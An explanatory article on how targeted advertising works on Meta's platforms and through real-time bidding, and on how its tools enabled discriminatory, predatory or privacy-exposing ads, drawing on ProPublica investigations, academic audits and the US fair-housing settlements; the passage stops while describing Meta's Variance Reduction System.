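# Unintended consequences of targeted advertising, and how technology firms anticipate misuse of their systems

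## How does targeted advertising work?

Targeted advertising uses personal data to decide who sees which ad. A social network or website can show two people different ads in the same space because a company holds data about each of them and has estimated how each is likely to respond. Advertisers pay for that precision, and their money lets Facebook, Instagram and many websites charge users nothing.

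Two decisions determine who sees an ad. The advertiser chooses who may see it, which is called targeting, and the platform then picks who in that group actually does, which is called delivery. Suppose a small shop in Ohio that sells running shoes online has a few hundred dollars to spend on an ad on Facebook or Instagram, both of which Meta owns.

### Choosing an audience

Meta holds data about the people the shop might reach long before the shop signs up. Those people entered some of it, such as their age. Meta infers other data. Instagram explains in its help pages that a person's details and actions together may suggest an interest in, say, cooking or fitness. A good deal comes from outside Meta's apps. According to Meta's *Audiences Overview*, a guide for advertisers, a business can put a piece of Meta's code, the Facebook Pixel, on its website to record what visitors do there. App makers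 can include Meta software that logs events in their apps, and shops can upload records of store visits and phone calls. So Meta can learn that somebody looked at running shoes on a site with no visible connection to Facebook.

The shop now describes the people it wants to reach. It can choose them by attributes, such as adults in Ohio with an interest in running. (Meta limits the categories advertisers can use for housing, job and credit ads, and how they can reach people under 18.) It can also make a customer-list audience by uploading the names, email addresses or phone numbers of people it already knows. The shop has to hash the list first, which means converting each entry into a string of characters that an outsider cannot easily turn back into the original. The same entry always produces the same string, so Meta can compare the shop's strings with those for its own users and add the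 people who match to the audience. Hashing protects the list from somebody who intercepts it, but Meta still learns which of its users are the shop's customers.

A customer list reaches only people who have already dealt with the shop. To reach strangers, the shop can ask Meta for a lookalike audience, made up of users similar to those on a given list. The list needs at least 100 people, according to Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*. The shop can choose an audience of between 1% and 20% of a country's users, and a larger percentage gives a looser match. In a country with 200 million users, a list of 100 customers could produce an audience of two million at the 1% setting. The similarity is statistical, and Meta warns that the lookalikes may not share a gender or location even if everyone on the original list does.

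Since September 2025, Meta has blocked customer lists and lookalike audiences that suggest a health condition or financial status. Meta gives "diabetes" and "credit score" as examples.

Meta can show an ad to people outside the audience the advertiser chose. Its Advantage+ audience feature, which is on by default, lets the delivery system search beyond the people the advertiser described. The system still keeps to the advertiser's location, minimum age, language and exclusion lists, according to Meta's *Advantage+ audience*. With the feature on, our shop could suggest an age range of 25 to 35, but the firm upper limit would stay at 65, and it could not insist on a minimum age above 25. Even with the feature off, Meta automatically widens interest and lookalike targeting for some twenty advertising goals, including clicks, store visits and website sales, according to Meta's *Advantage Targeting*.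 In that case, the advertiser's choices of age, gender and location still hold. So if our shop targets runners, its ad may also reach people who have never shown an interest in running but whom Meta expects to buy the shoes.

### The auction

Each time somebody opens Instagram and a space for an ad comes up, Meta gathers the ads whose audiences include that person and holds an ad auction, an automatic contest that decides which ad fills the space. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Meta gives every ad a score and shows the one with the highest. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, print the formula:

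**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is how much the advertiser values the action it wants, such as a visit to its website. The estimated action rate is Meta's estimate of the chance that this person will take that action after seeing this ad. Multiplying the two gives the expected value to the advertiser of showing the ad once. If a visit is worth $5 and has a 4% chance of happening, one showing is worth 20 cents. The quality score is Meta's judgement of the ad itself. It falls when people hide the ad, or when the ad contains sensational language or pleas for clicks.

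For example, the shoe shop bids $5 for ad A, and a meal-kit company bids $8 for ad B. Both ads have a quality score of 0.02, and both advertisers have included the same two people in their audiences. Meta's models estimate that user 1 has a 4% chance of acting on A and a 2% chance of acting on B, while user 2 has a 1% chance for A and a 2% chance for B.

| | Ad A (bid $5) | Ad B (bid $8) | Winner |
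|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 8 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.18 | A |
| User 2 | 5 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 8 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.18 | B |

User 1 sees shoes and user 2 sees meal kits, although each advertiser was willing to reach both users and bid the same amount for each. Only the prediction for ad A differs between the two users, so that prediction split the audience. The shop would have to bid more than $16 to win user 2, and the meal-kit company would have to bid more than $10 to win user 1. With equal quality scores and the current bids, A wins whenever its estimated action rate is more than 1.6 times B's. When the auction applies this rule to every user in Ohio, the shoe ad reaches only a particular part of the audience that the shop defined.

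Advertisers have less control in practice than in the example. They generally give Meta a budget, and Meta's software then sets a bid for each user. They never learn those bids or what each user cost. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning therefore controls every term in the formula, including the bid. Instagram's help pages say that Meta may also make "adjustments" that affect who wins and what they pay. Meta has charged some advertisers more when it suspected them of running scams.

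Since so much depends on the estimated action rate, Meta spends heavily on improving it. GEM, the model behind ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, now trains on several thousand of the newest graphics processors, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), and the computation used to train it has quadrupled in twelve months. The models also update their estimates as people view, click on or hide an ad, so the responses of the first few hundred viewers help determine who sees it next.

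Advertisers count the results in two ways. Impressions are the number of times the ad appeared, and reach is the number of different people who saw it. Ten impressions can mean that ten people saw the ad once or that one person saw it ten times.

### Real-time bidding on websites and apps

On Facebook and Instagram, Meta holds the data, makes the predictions and owns the ad space. According to Instagram's help pages, Meta does not sell people's information to advertisers. It has little need to for this kind of advertising, because advertisers pay Meta to show ads to people chosen by its predictions and never see who those people are. On the rest of the web, different companies usually hold the data, make the predictions and own the ad space, so they have to send the data to one another.

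Suppose the shoe shop also wants to advertise on a recipe website. It will probably buy the space through real-time bidding, an auction that takes place in the fraction of a second while the page loads. Geoghegan (2025), in *What is Real Time Bidding?*, distinguishes three kinds of company that operate between the advertiser and the website. A supply-side platform works for the website and helps it offer its ad space. An advertising exchange runs the auction. A demand-side platform works for the advertisers, estimates what showing the visitor an ad is worth to each of them, and sets their bids. Large companies often work for both buyers and sellers, and a website can use several supply-side platforms.

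The message that sets the auction going is the bid request. Two specifications govern its contents on the web, as *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) explains: Google's Authorized Buyers and an industry standard, OpenRTB. Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for DSPs*, which this ad exchange updated in October 2026, gives a good idea of the range. Most fields are optional, but a full request can include:

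- the address of the page or the name of the app, and the page the reader came from
- the reader's IP address, which identifies their internet connection
- the make and model of the device, and its advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same device again
- latitude and longitude, city and postal code
- the exchange's own identifier for the reader, the buyer's identifier, and others from outside companies
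- further attributes that the website or a data company has attached to the reader

Much of this reveals little on a recipe site, but on a page about depression, the page address combined with an advertising ID is already sensitive. When an American reader opts out of the sale of their data, Index Exchange removes the identifiers from the request, replaces the last part of the IP address with a zero, and rounds the coordinates to two decimal places, which makes them accurate to about a third of a mile at best.

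Each demand-side platform then has a few milliseconds to make its own version of Meta's calculation. If, to use invented figures, the shop makes $40 on a sale and the platform estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that one impression leads to a sale, the impression is worth 0.4 cents, or $4 per thousand, the unit in which the trade quotes prices. If the request shows that the reader looked at running shoes yesterday, the estimate might rise to 1 in 2,000, making the same space worth $20 per thousand. This difference in value is why the reader's data is shared. In a first-price auction, one of the types that Index Exchange lists, the highest bidder pays what it bid, and in this example the shoe ad wins and appears beside the recipe.

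Companies that lose an ad auction still receive data about the reader, because bidders need a description of the reader to price an impression. As the trade publication PPC Land puts it, "Most recipients will not buy. All of them see the request." Estimates of the number of recipients vary widely. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote in December 2024 that each auction potentially has dozens of bidders. *RTB online ad auctions*, from the human rights group the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, cites documentation from the advertising industry's European association saying that "thousands" of companies may receive the data from one broadcast. The larger figure probably covers all companies with permission to receive such data, and the smaller one only those that take part in a typical auction.

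ICCL (2022) estimated that real-time bidding exposed the online activity and location of the average American 747 times a day, and of the average European 376 times a day, and that Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the United States. ICCL was in litigation against the industry in three European courts at the time, and the figures are now more than four years old, so they are better as a guide to scale than as current measurements. This exposure reflects commercial pressure. Requests with more personal data attract higher bids, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and FTC staff note that buyers have historically pushed websites to share as much as possible.

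### Feeds rank posts with similar predictions

The posts around the ads go through a similar process, without the bids. A recommendation system is software that ranks posts, videos or accounts for each user by predicted response. Facebook's main feed uses one that is separate from the ad system. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the software first collects everything that a user's friends, groups and followed pages have posted, except posts that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. A lightweight model cuts this down to about 500 posts. Larger models then predict how the user will respond to each one, and the feed orders the posts by a score based on those predictions.

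Meta says the goal is to show people what they will find most relevant and valuable. The predictions mostly concern behaviour, such as whether the user will scroll past a post, open it full screen, or follow a link out of Facebook and stay on the other site. The inputs include how many times the user watched a video for more than 30 seconds in the past two weeks, which does not measure whether they valued what they watched.

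### The case for targeting

Targeting can benefit both small advertisers and users. Without it, the Ohio shoe shop would have to pay to reach everybody who reads a newspaper or drives past a billboard, most of whom do not run, and a few hundred dollars would buy it very little. Big brands can afford that waste, but most small firms with unusual products cannot. Users gain because websites earn more from readers whom advertisers can recognise, and that income helps to keep services free. The size of this benefit to users is hard to measure, because a site with no personal data could still sell ads that match the subject of the page, for less money, and nobody can easily observe how many free services would survive on that income.

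There is better evidence that targeting benefits advertisers, because Apple in effect ran an experiment in April 2021, when it began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta could no longer see much of what iPhone users did after they saw an ad. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses data on online retailers' advertising spending, ad performance and revenue to measure the effects. It reports that click-through rates, the share of impressions that lead to a click, fell by 37% on the Meta ads that the change affected most, the ones Meta optimises for purchases. Firms moved some of their spending to Google, but those that had relied most on Meta still lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to firms that had relied on it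 less, depending on the method of estimation. Smaller retailers bore most of the loss. An account of the research in the UCLA Anderson Review put the revenue gap at 37%, which matches the click-through figure only by coincidence.

Daniel McCarthy, a co-author, told Smith Brain Trust (2024), a University of Maryland business school publication, that small companies had not been able to move their marketing money to another channel: "They just took the hit."

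The range of 8% to 40% is wide, and it measures how far the heavily exposed firms fell behind the others. If some of their lost customers bought from a competitor that depended less on Meta, the economy as a whole lost less than the gap suggests. The study also doesn't put a value on the privacy that iPhone users gained. Still, even 8% is a lot of money for a small shop, and that loss came from restricting only one kind of targeting data, the tracking of people across other companies' apps and sites. Advertisers could still target people by age, location and what they did on Facebook itself.

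### Three routes to harm

An advertiser can misuse these tools, because everything the shoe shop did with its customer list works equally well for somebody with worse motives. A lookalike audience built from a list of fraud victims would contain people who resemble those victims, and the function that excludes existing customers from a shoe ad can also keep a group of people from seeing an ad for a rental flat. In such cases, a person makes a harmful choice using tools the platform provides.

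The optimisation can also unintentionally skew ad delivery by gender and race, even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral, as Imana and colleagues note in their review of earlier experiments. If ad A were for a job instead of shoes, and user 1 and user 2 were a man and a woman, the same arithmetic would show the job only to the man, although the employer's audience included both and no one had told the system to consider sex.

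Targeted advertising can also expose personal data. Real-time bidding sends it to companies that the reader has never heard of, and largely relies on them not to misuse it. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, a data broker, had collected and kept information about people from auctions it had lost, and had sold sensitive location data, including visits to healthcare facilities and places of worship. The FTC's final order bars the company from collecting data from these auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. The exchanges' own rules had already prohibited using the data for anything but advertising, but according to the agency's staff, experts had warned that few technical controls, if any, stopped a losing bidder from keeping it.

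## How have advertisers misused targeting tools?

Advertisers need no technical skill to keep certain people from seeing an ad, because platforms offer exclusion as a standard feature. In October 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, tested which exclusions Facebook would allow.

At the time, Facebook sorted users into "ethnic affinities", which it guessed from the pages and posts they had liked. ProPublica bought an ad aimed at house hunters and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. Since 1968, US law has prohibited housing ads that show a racial preference, and a civil rights lawyer who saw the exclusion options called them "massively illegal". ProPublica later clarified that the test ad did not offer a home, so it showed that the tool allowed these exclusions, but not that any landlord had used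 them.

Facebook replied that its rules already banned discrimination and that an affinity was not a race. Steve Satterfield, a privacy manager there, gave a harmless use for the exclusion option: an advertiser might run a campaign in English that leaves out the Hispanic group, run another in Spanish, and compare the results. His example explains why the option existed, but not why Facebook's review allowed it on an ad in the housing categories.

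Newspapers had dealt with discriminatory housing ads decades earlier. The New York Times has screened housing ads since it lost a fair housing lawsuit in 1989, and its software flags possible code words, such as "near churches", for a person to check. A reviewer who read ProPublica's ad would have found nothing wrong with it, because the discrimination was in the audience settings, which the excluded people could not see.

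Two weeks after the article, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity as a filter on ads for housing, jobs and credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced an automated system to enforce the promise. That November ProPublica tested Facebook again with dozens of rental ads, including one for a fictional apartment. It asked Facebook not to show them to groups such as African Americans, Jews, mothers of high school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad, nearly all of them within three minutes. It still offered the ethnic option, but had renamed it "multicultural affinity" and moved it from the "demographics" menu to "behaviors". Facebook also approved an ad that excluded no group but targeted only the Brooklyn ZIP codes where most residents are white.

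Facebook blamed a "technical failure" for the missing checks and said the system had flagged millions of other ads.

ProPublica placed all these ads itself, so they don't show how many landlords did the same. For job ads, there is evidence from real employers. In December 2017 ProPublica and The New York Times went through ads that readers had collected from their own Facebook pages, many of which included Facebook's explanation of why the reader was seeing the ad. Verizon had limited an ad for financial analysts to people aged 25 to 36, and UPS had looked for package handlers aged 18 to 24. Dozens of large employers, including Facebook, had restricted job ads by age. ProPublica also bought its own job ads on Google and LinkedIn that excluded people over 40, and both companies approved them instantly. LinkedIn then changed its system. Google said it does not stop advertisers from targeting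 by age.

Facebook did not apologise this time. Rob Goldman, a vice president, called age targeting an accepted industry practice that helps people of all ages find work, and several employers compared it to advertising in a magazine for young readers. But an older person can buy that magazine and see the ads, whereas someone outside a Facebook audience never learns that the ad exists. ProPublica reported that in 2019 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, found "reasonable cause" to conclude that seven employers had broken the law by excluding older workers, women or both from Facebook job ads. Such a finding can lead to a settlement or a lawsuit, but it is not a court judgment.

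### Antisemitic categories that software created

In September 2017 ProPublica followed up a tip and found "Jew hater" among the categories that Facebook offered to advertisers, with 2,274 people in it. Facebook's software had created the category automatically from users' profiles, where some people had most likely entered the phrase as their field of study or employer.

The "Jew hater" category was too small to use alone. Facebook's software suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment", the American constitutional right to bear arms. ProPublica instead added other antisemitic categories, as well as the Nazi SS and the Nazi Party, which the system listed as employers, and finally people interested in a German far-right party. It spent $30 on three ads for its own articles and posts. Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes, and they reached 5,897 people. Few of those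 people may have come from the "Jew hater" category, because the far-right party accounted for 194,600 people in the first ad's audience and the other categories for a few thousand.

Facebook removed the antisemitic categories, promised new safeguards, and said advertisers had not used these audiences widely. That is plausible, since one of the audiences contained a single person. The year before, ProPublica had downloaded more than 29,000 of Facebook's categories and found none that were antisemitic. Either ProPublica's list was incomplete or Facebook's software had added the antisemitic categories since then, and apparently nobody at Facebook was checking new categories.

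### Why deleting the options did not work

Facebook's main remedy was to remove options, including thousands from the exclusion menu in April 2018 and 5,000 more targeting options that August. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, had already explained why this would not be enough. They argued that regulators should judge an ad by who is in its audience, whatever options the advertiser used to select them.

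To do that, they calculated a representation ratio, which is the share of a group included in an audience divided by the share of everyone else included. If an audience includes 20% of Black users and 5% of other users, the ratio is 4. They suggested treating ratios above 1.25 or below 0.8 as discriminatory, by analogy with a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. The comparison has to be limited to people to whom the ad is relevant, because an ad for men's clothes can reasonably go mostly to men.

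They then rebuilt the forbidden audiences in three ways. The simplest was to use a proxy, a harmless-looking attribute that stands in for a sensitive one. Among Facebook users they matched to North Carolina voter records, the African-American affinity option had a ratio of 7.06 for Black users. The option "very liberal" had a ratio of 6.44, so an advertiser who lost the first could pick the second and get an audience almost as skewed. Facebook also let advertisers choose from hundreds of thousands of narrower interests. People with the African-American affinity made up 89% of the audience for BlackNews.com, compared with 16% of Facebook's US users. BlackNews.com is an obvious proxy, but Facebook's suggestion tool could supply subtler ones. For the travel site myGayTrip.com, it suggested the actor Matt Dallas, whose audience contained 51 times the usual share of men interested in men.

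Advertisers can bypass the menu of targeting options by uploading a customer list. Speicher and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter file, which records race and sex, to make lists of 10,000 voters, such as women or Black voters. They uploaded the names, addresses and phone numbers, and Facebook matched around two-thirds of the voters to accounts. According to Facebook's data, 91% of the matched users from the list of women were women, and 83% of those from the list of Black voters had the African-American affinity. The uploads contained no column for race or sex, so a check for sensitive attributes would have found none.

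Advertisers can expand such a list with a lookalike audience. From 10,000 names, Facebook could build five audiences of about 4.2 million people each, ranked by similarity to the people on the list. African-American affinity was 5.5 times as common in a list of Black voters as among US users generally. It was 5.2 times as common in the closest lookalike audience and 5.1 times as common in the next closest. Speicher and colleagues did not advertise to any of these people and relied on Facebook's approximate estimates of audience size, but the gaps are far too large for rounding to explain.

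### The 2019 settlement and Special Ad Audiences

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018 because landlords could exclude protected groups from the audiences for their ads. Facebook settled in March 2019. For housing, job and credit ads, it agreed to remove targeting by age, gender and ethnic affinity, along with options that appeared related to other protected characteristics. It also agreed to stop using age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code or which sex a user was interested in to build lookalike audiences for those ads. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

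Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made a difference. They uploaded lists of New York voters with a known proportion of men, asked Facebook to build both kinds of audience from each list, and showed both the same ad for Google's search engine.

| Source list | Share of source group, lookalike | Share of source group, Special Ad Audience |
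|---|---|---|
| Only women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| Only men | over 99% men | over 95% men |

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated it from each audience's overlap with large samples of North Carolina voters. The Special Ad Audience built from a list of Black voters contained 62% of the Black sample and 12% of the white one, compared with 61% and 16% for the ordinary lookalike. When they repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, Special Ad Audiences were still skewed, though slightly less than lookalikes. These estimates cover only people the researchers could identify in the voter file, a small part of each audience.

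Researchers also imitated an employer who wants more people like its current staff. To list possible Facebook employees, they generated millions of addresses ending in @fb.com, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. A job ad shown to the resulting Special Ad Audience went to men 88% of the time, against 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer who had chosen the tool to avoid discrimination would have been misled.

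After the settlement removed labels such as gender, the tool could still use patterns in people's behavior that correlate with them. Lookalike software searches for whatever distinguishes the people on an advertiser's list from everyone else. If they are all women, the pages they like and the sites they visit will differ on average from those of men, and the software can use those differences to find other women without reading the gender field. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the agreement or building the tool wrongly. Meta dropped the tool after a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department.

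### Political ads

In January 2022, Facebook removed targeting options that referred to political affiliation, race, religion and other sensitive subjects for every kind of ad, which gave political advertisers a reason to look for proxies. Facebook publishes some data on how these advertisers target their ads. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected this data for all 22,479 accounts that ran political ads in the United States in the month before the 2022 midterm elections. To measure how strongly each interest was associated with a party, race or ethnicity, they uploaded lists of Republican, Democratic, white, Black and Hispanic voters from seven Southern states and asked Facebook how many people on each list had the interest.

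Advertisers spent $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Ted Nugent, a musician and outspoken Republican. Some 12.3% of the Republicans had that interest, and 5.2% of the Democrats. So the exclusion removed about one Republican in eight, along with one Democrat in twenty, which makes it a crude way to avoid Republicans. Proxies for race were much sharper. Advertisers spent $1.2 million on ads for people interested in The Shade Room, a celebrity news outlet, and that interest was roughly 15 times as common among Black voters as among white ones. (One ad can use many interests, so these sums overlap.)

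An interest can work as a proxy for race even when Facebook is wrong about what users like. Facebook assigned the interest "The Breakfast Club (movie)", a 1985 film, mainly to Black users, probably because it had confused the film with a radio show of the same name.

Whether anybody was harmed is less clear. Both parties mostly used proxies to find their own supporters, and a campaign that skips Ted Nugent's fans seems no worse than one that skips a hostile neighbourhood when canvassing. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues object that Facebook meant to forbid this kind of targeting, and that proxies make it harder to detect. More persuasively, they argue that advertisers of housing, jobs and health products are likely to use proxies too, and that nobody outside the company can check because Facebook publishes targeting data only for political ads.

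Foreign governments can also use proxies to target ethnic groups. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that it had found $100,000 worth of ads from inauthentic accounts that appeared to be Russian. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran thousands of ads around the 2016 US presidential election to divide Americans and lower turnout among Black voters. It reached Black users through interests such as "Malcolm X" and "African-American history", and Hispanic users through "Chicano rap". Because the campaign could use these interests, deleting the ethnic options that Facebook still offered for political ads in 2016 would not have hindered it. Facebook later acknowledged that 126 million people had seen Russia-linked content. Unpaid posts probably account for most of that total, since $100,000 would be less than a dollar per thousand people.

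People fear political microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to narrow groups, partly because it may persuade too well. This fear grew in 2018, when a whistleblower revealed that Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had used data on Facebook users to build psychological profiles. Experiments suggest that tailoring helps. Matz and colleagues wrote ads for particular personality types, used proxies to find people of those types, and got more clicks when ad and personality matched. In an experiment on policy issues by Tappin and colleagues, messages tailored to people's demographics and psychology did up to 70% better than the best single message for everyone.

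Neither result comes close to showing that microtargeting swings elections. Clicks don't measure votes, and the 70% gain is relative. If an ordinary ad moves opinion by one point on a 100-point scale, the tailored one moves it by at most 1.7. That could matter in a very close race, if the effect lasted until election day and the other side did nothing similar. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, who summarise both experiments, say it is difficult to demonstrate that narrow targeting influences people.

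Tailoring may do more harm by keeping ads away from people who would complain about them. Ribeiro and colleagues showed some of the Russian ads to a representative sample of voters. People in the ethnic group an ad targeted were less likely to notice misinformation in the ad or report it, and more likely to approve of it. This weakens oversight because platforms depend partly on users to report bad ads. Campaigns can also target the other side's voters with discouraging messages, as Trump's did with Democrats in 2016.

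Facebook's public archive of political ads, opened in 2018, helps only partly because it totals each advertiser's targeting by the week, so researchers often cannot tell which audience saw which ad. Other companies have gone further. Google limits political targeting to age, gender and location, and TikTok bans political ads. New EU rules require users to opt in to political targeting.

### Teenagers, gamblers and people in debt

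Targeting can also do harm by including people. In 2017 The Australian, a newspaper, obtained leaked documents which indicated that Facebook was identifying teenagers who felt "insecure", "worthless", "stressed" or "anxious", for use in targeting. As Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues describe them, the documents concern what Facebook could detect, which is alarming but does not establish that an advertiser bought access to these teenagers.

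There is firmer evidence that Facebook has approved harmful ads aimed at teenagers. *Profiling by Proxy* (Dent, 2025), a report for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, describes two tests by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog. In 2021 Facebook approved the project's ads for alcohol, gambling, pharmaceutical drugs and weight loss products for audiences aged 13 to 17. The testers could also target teenagers with an interest in "extreme weight loss". Meta has since restricted advertisers to age and location when they target under-18s, but in 2024 it again approved ads for that age group, this time promoting dangerous diet tips, vaping and prescription drug abuse, with pictures from Meta's own AI image tool. The new limits did not prevent this because advertisers can still target teenagers by age. Meta's review of the ads' content failed to catch them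 both times.

Platforms can be advertisers too. Dent also reports a 2024 accusation that Google and Meta used proxies for age, such as online activity and app downloads, to show Instagram ads to 13-to-17-year-olds on YouTube, despite Google's ban on targeting minors. Google cancelled the campaign and said it does not allow such targeting.

Gambling companies can use the same tools as any shop to win back lapsed customers and find more people like their best ones, but their best customers include people who cannot stop gambling. When researchers for the charity Clean Up Gambling visited 37 gambling sites, they counted more than 2,000 transmissions of data to 44 companies, including Facebook and Google. The data included an estimate of what a lapsed gambler would be worth if they came back. In 2025 The Observer, a British newspaper, tested 150 gambling sites and found many that sent visitors'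 data to Meta without consent, through the same tracking code that the shoe shop used. Gambling ads then filled the tester's Facebook page, including ads from companies that had not shared the data. Given that sequence, the shared data very likely caused the ads, though Meta's software could have shown some of them for other reasons.

British regulators and courts have acted on a small part of this. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reprimanded Sky Bet for using data unlawfully, and the High Court ruled in favour of a former gambling addict who had not validly agreed to the profiling that encouraged him to bet. Meta requires gambling companies to get permission before they advertise, and bans them from targeting minors. But it does not require written permission for "social casino" games, which sell credits for casino-style play and pay out no money.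 Dent cites evidence that the makers of these games have used Facebook data to target their biggest spenders.

Targeted ads can harm borrowers by denying young people an offer, or by steering people in financial trouble towards expensive loans that can trap them in debt. In 2021 The Markup, an American news site, found a credit card ad on Facebook that excluded people under 25. Since early 2025 Meta has applied its restrictions on financial ads in the UK and most of Europe, so lenders there can no longer target by age, gender or postcode. Dent found that they could still choose interests that hint at a low income, such as renting a home or looking for work. She did not run an ad to see who would receive it, so her report does not measure the effect of this likely loophole.

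Dent recommends contextual advertising, which matches ads to what a person is reading or searching for and ignores their profile. This would help gamblers whom advertisers target across the internet based on their browsing, but it would do little for borrowers. In another of her examples, Google showed ads for poor-quality credit to people who searched for "quick money now" and "need money help". A lender can guess that somebody who types those words is desperate without having a personal profile of them. A ban on advertising the product would be harder to get around in this way than a ban on particular kinds of targeting. Facebook has banned ads for payday loans since 2015.

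## How can ad delivery discriminate when the advertiser did not ask for it?

A landlord or employer can choose a balanced audience and still reach mostly one sex or one race, because the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Researchers saw signs of this for years before they could explain it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study of government advertising, cites Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google's ad system was more likely to deliver ads for arrest records with Black names than with white ones. Later, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran ads for careers in science and technology without favouring either sex. Facebook showed the ads to more men than women, even though it had more female users and women were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that price was the cause, because if other advertisers bid more to reach women,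 an ad aimed at everybody will lose more of those auctions.

Neither finding showed who was responsible, because an outsider sees only the final audience, which depends on the advertiser's targeting, competing bids, the time of day and the platform's predictions. When the US housing department, HUD, accused Facebook of discrimination in 2019, the company replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part.

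### Changing only the ad

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested how an ad's content affects who sees it. The researchers ran groups of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changed one feature, such as the picture. Rival bids and the time of day affect every ad in a group equally, so if the ads reach different people, the changed feature must be the reason. The study used hundreds of ads and cost a little over $8,500.

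To get a neutral audience, the researchers generated random American phone numbers and uploaded them as customer lists. Facebook matched about 220,000 people on each list of a million numbers. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers used location as a proxy. From North Carolina's voter file, they took 400,000 white voters in the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington areas and 400,000 Black voters in areas such as Charlotte and Greensboro, and combined them into one audience. Anybody the ad reached in Raleigh was almost certainly white. They also built a second audience with the regions swapped, so that they would not mistake a difference between cities for one between races. About 10% of delivery fell outside these areas, where they could not infer race.

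Changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, shifted the same ad's audience from more than 55% male at the lowest budgets to less than 45% male at the highest. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's suspicion that ads cost more to show to women. If, to use invented figures, an ad space cost 2 cents to win in front of a woman and 1 cent in front of a man, an advertiser whose budget allowed bids of 1.5 cents would reach only men, without having chosen to.

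An ad's content had a much larger effect. Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience more than 80% male, and cosmetics ads an audience more than 90% female. Hip-hop ads could reach an audience more than 85% Black, and country music ads an audience more than 80% white. The picture mattered most. When the researchers paired a headline and text stereotypically of interest to men with a picture stereotypically of interest to women, the ad went to women at the same rate as one aimed entirely at women.

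Facebook's software very likely classified ad images automatically and predicted who would respond before anybody had. To check whether it had instead learned only from the first viewers, showing the bodybuilding ad to more men because men kept clicking on it, Ali and colleagues made the pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the image data was still in the file. Delivery still differed depending on the hidden picture, even though viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see.

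The researchers then ran ads for real jobs and homes and asked Facebook to optimise them for clicks. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. For supermarket cashier ads it was 85% female, and for taxi company ads it was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, while others with the same budget reached one that was about 51% Black. These were the most extreme results from a small set of ads, and they don't show who sees the average job ad.

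A defender of Facebook could say that its predictions are right, and that if more men than women click on lumber jobs, showing those ads equally to both wastes the employer's money and some women's time. Corpus and Koenecke partly agree, noting that when two groups respond to an ad at different rates, forcing equal delivery makes the system perform worse, even if its predictions are perfect.

I think most people would accept this defence for bodybuilding ads, but it is much weaker for jobs. A click measures curiosity and is weak evidence of who could do the work or would accept it. A woman who would be glad to work in a sawmill may never see the ad, because Facebook predicts her behavior partly from the behavior of similar people. American law also protects equal access to housing, jobs and credit, regardless of what the average member of a group clicks on.

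Ali and colleagues left the legal questions to lawyers, but suggested that their results could weaken a defence platforms often use under Section 230, a US law that protects them from liability for what other people publish on them. It is harder for a platform to present itself as a neutral publisher when it chooses who sees a job ad.

Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann extended the method to job ads in 2021 and education ads in 2024. They ran ads for different opportunities at the same time, targeted at the same people, to see which ads the algorithm showed more often to which groups. Ads for predatory colleges, which leave students with debt and a degree of little value, went more often to Black users than to white users. The researchers argued that such skews may break laws against discrimination in employment and education.

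### The 2022 settlement

HUD's August 2018 complaint against Facebook covered ad delivery as well as targeting, while the civil rights groups' 2019 settlement dealt only with the tools that advertisers use. The Justice Department took HUD's case to court on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the case was the first in which the United States challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

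Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed but trivial for Meta. More importantly, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the group of people who see a housing ad more like the group who could have seen it.

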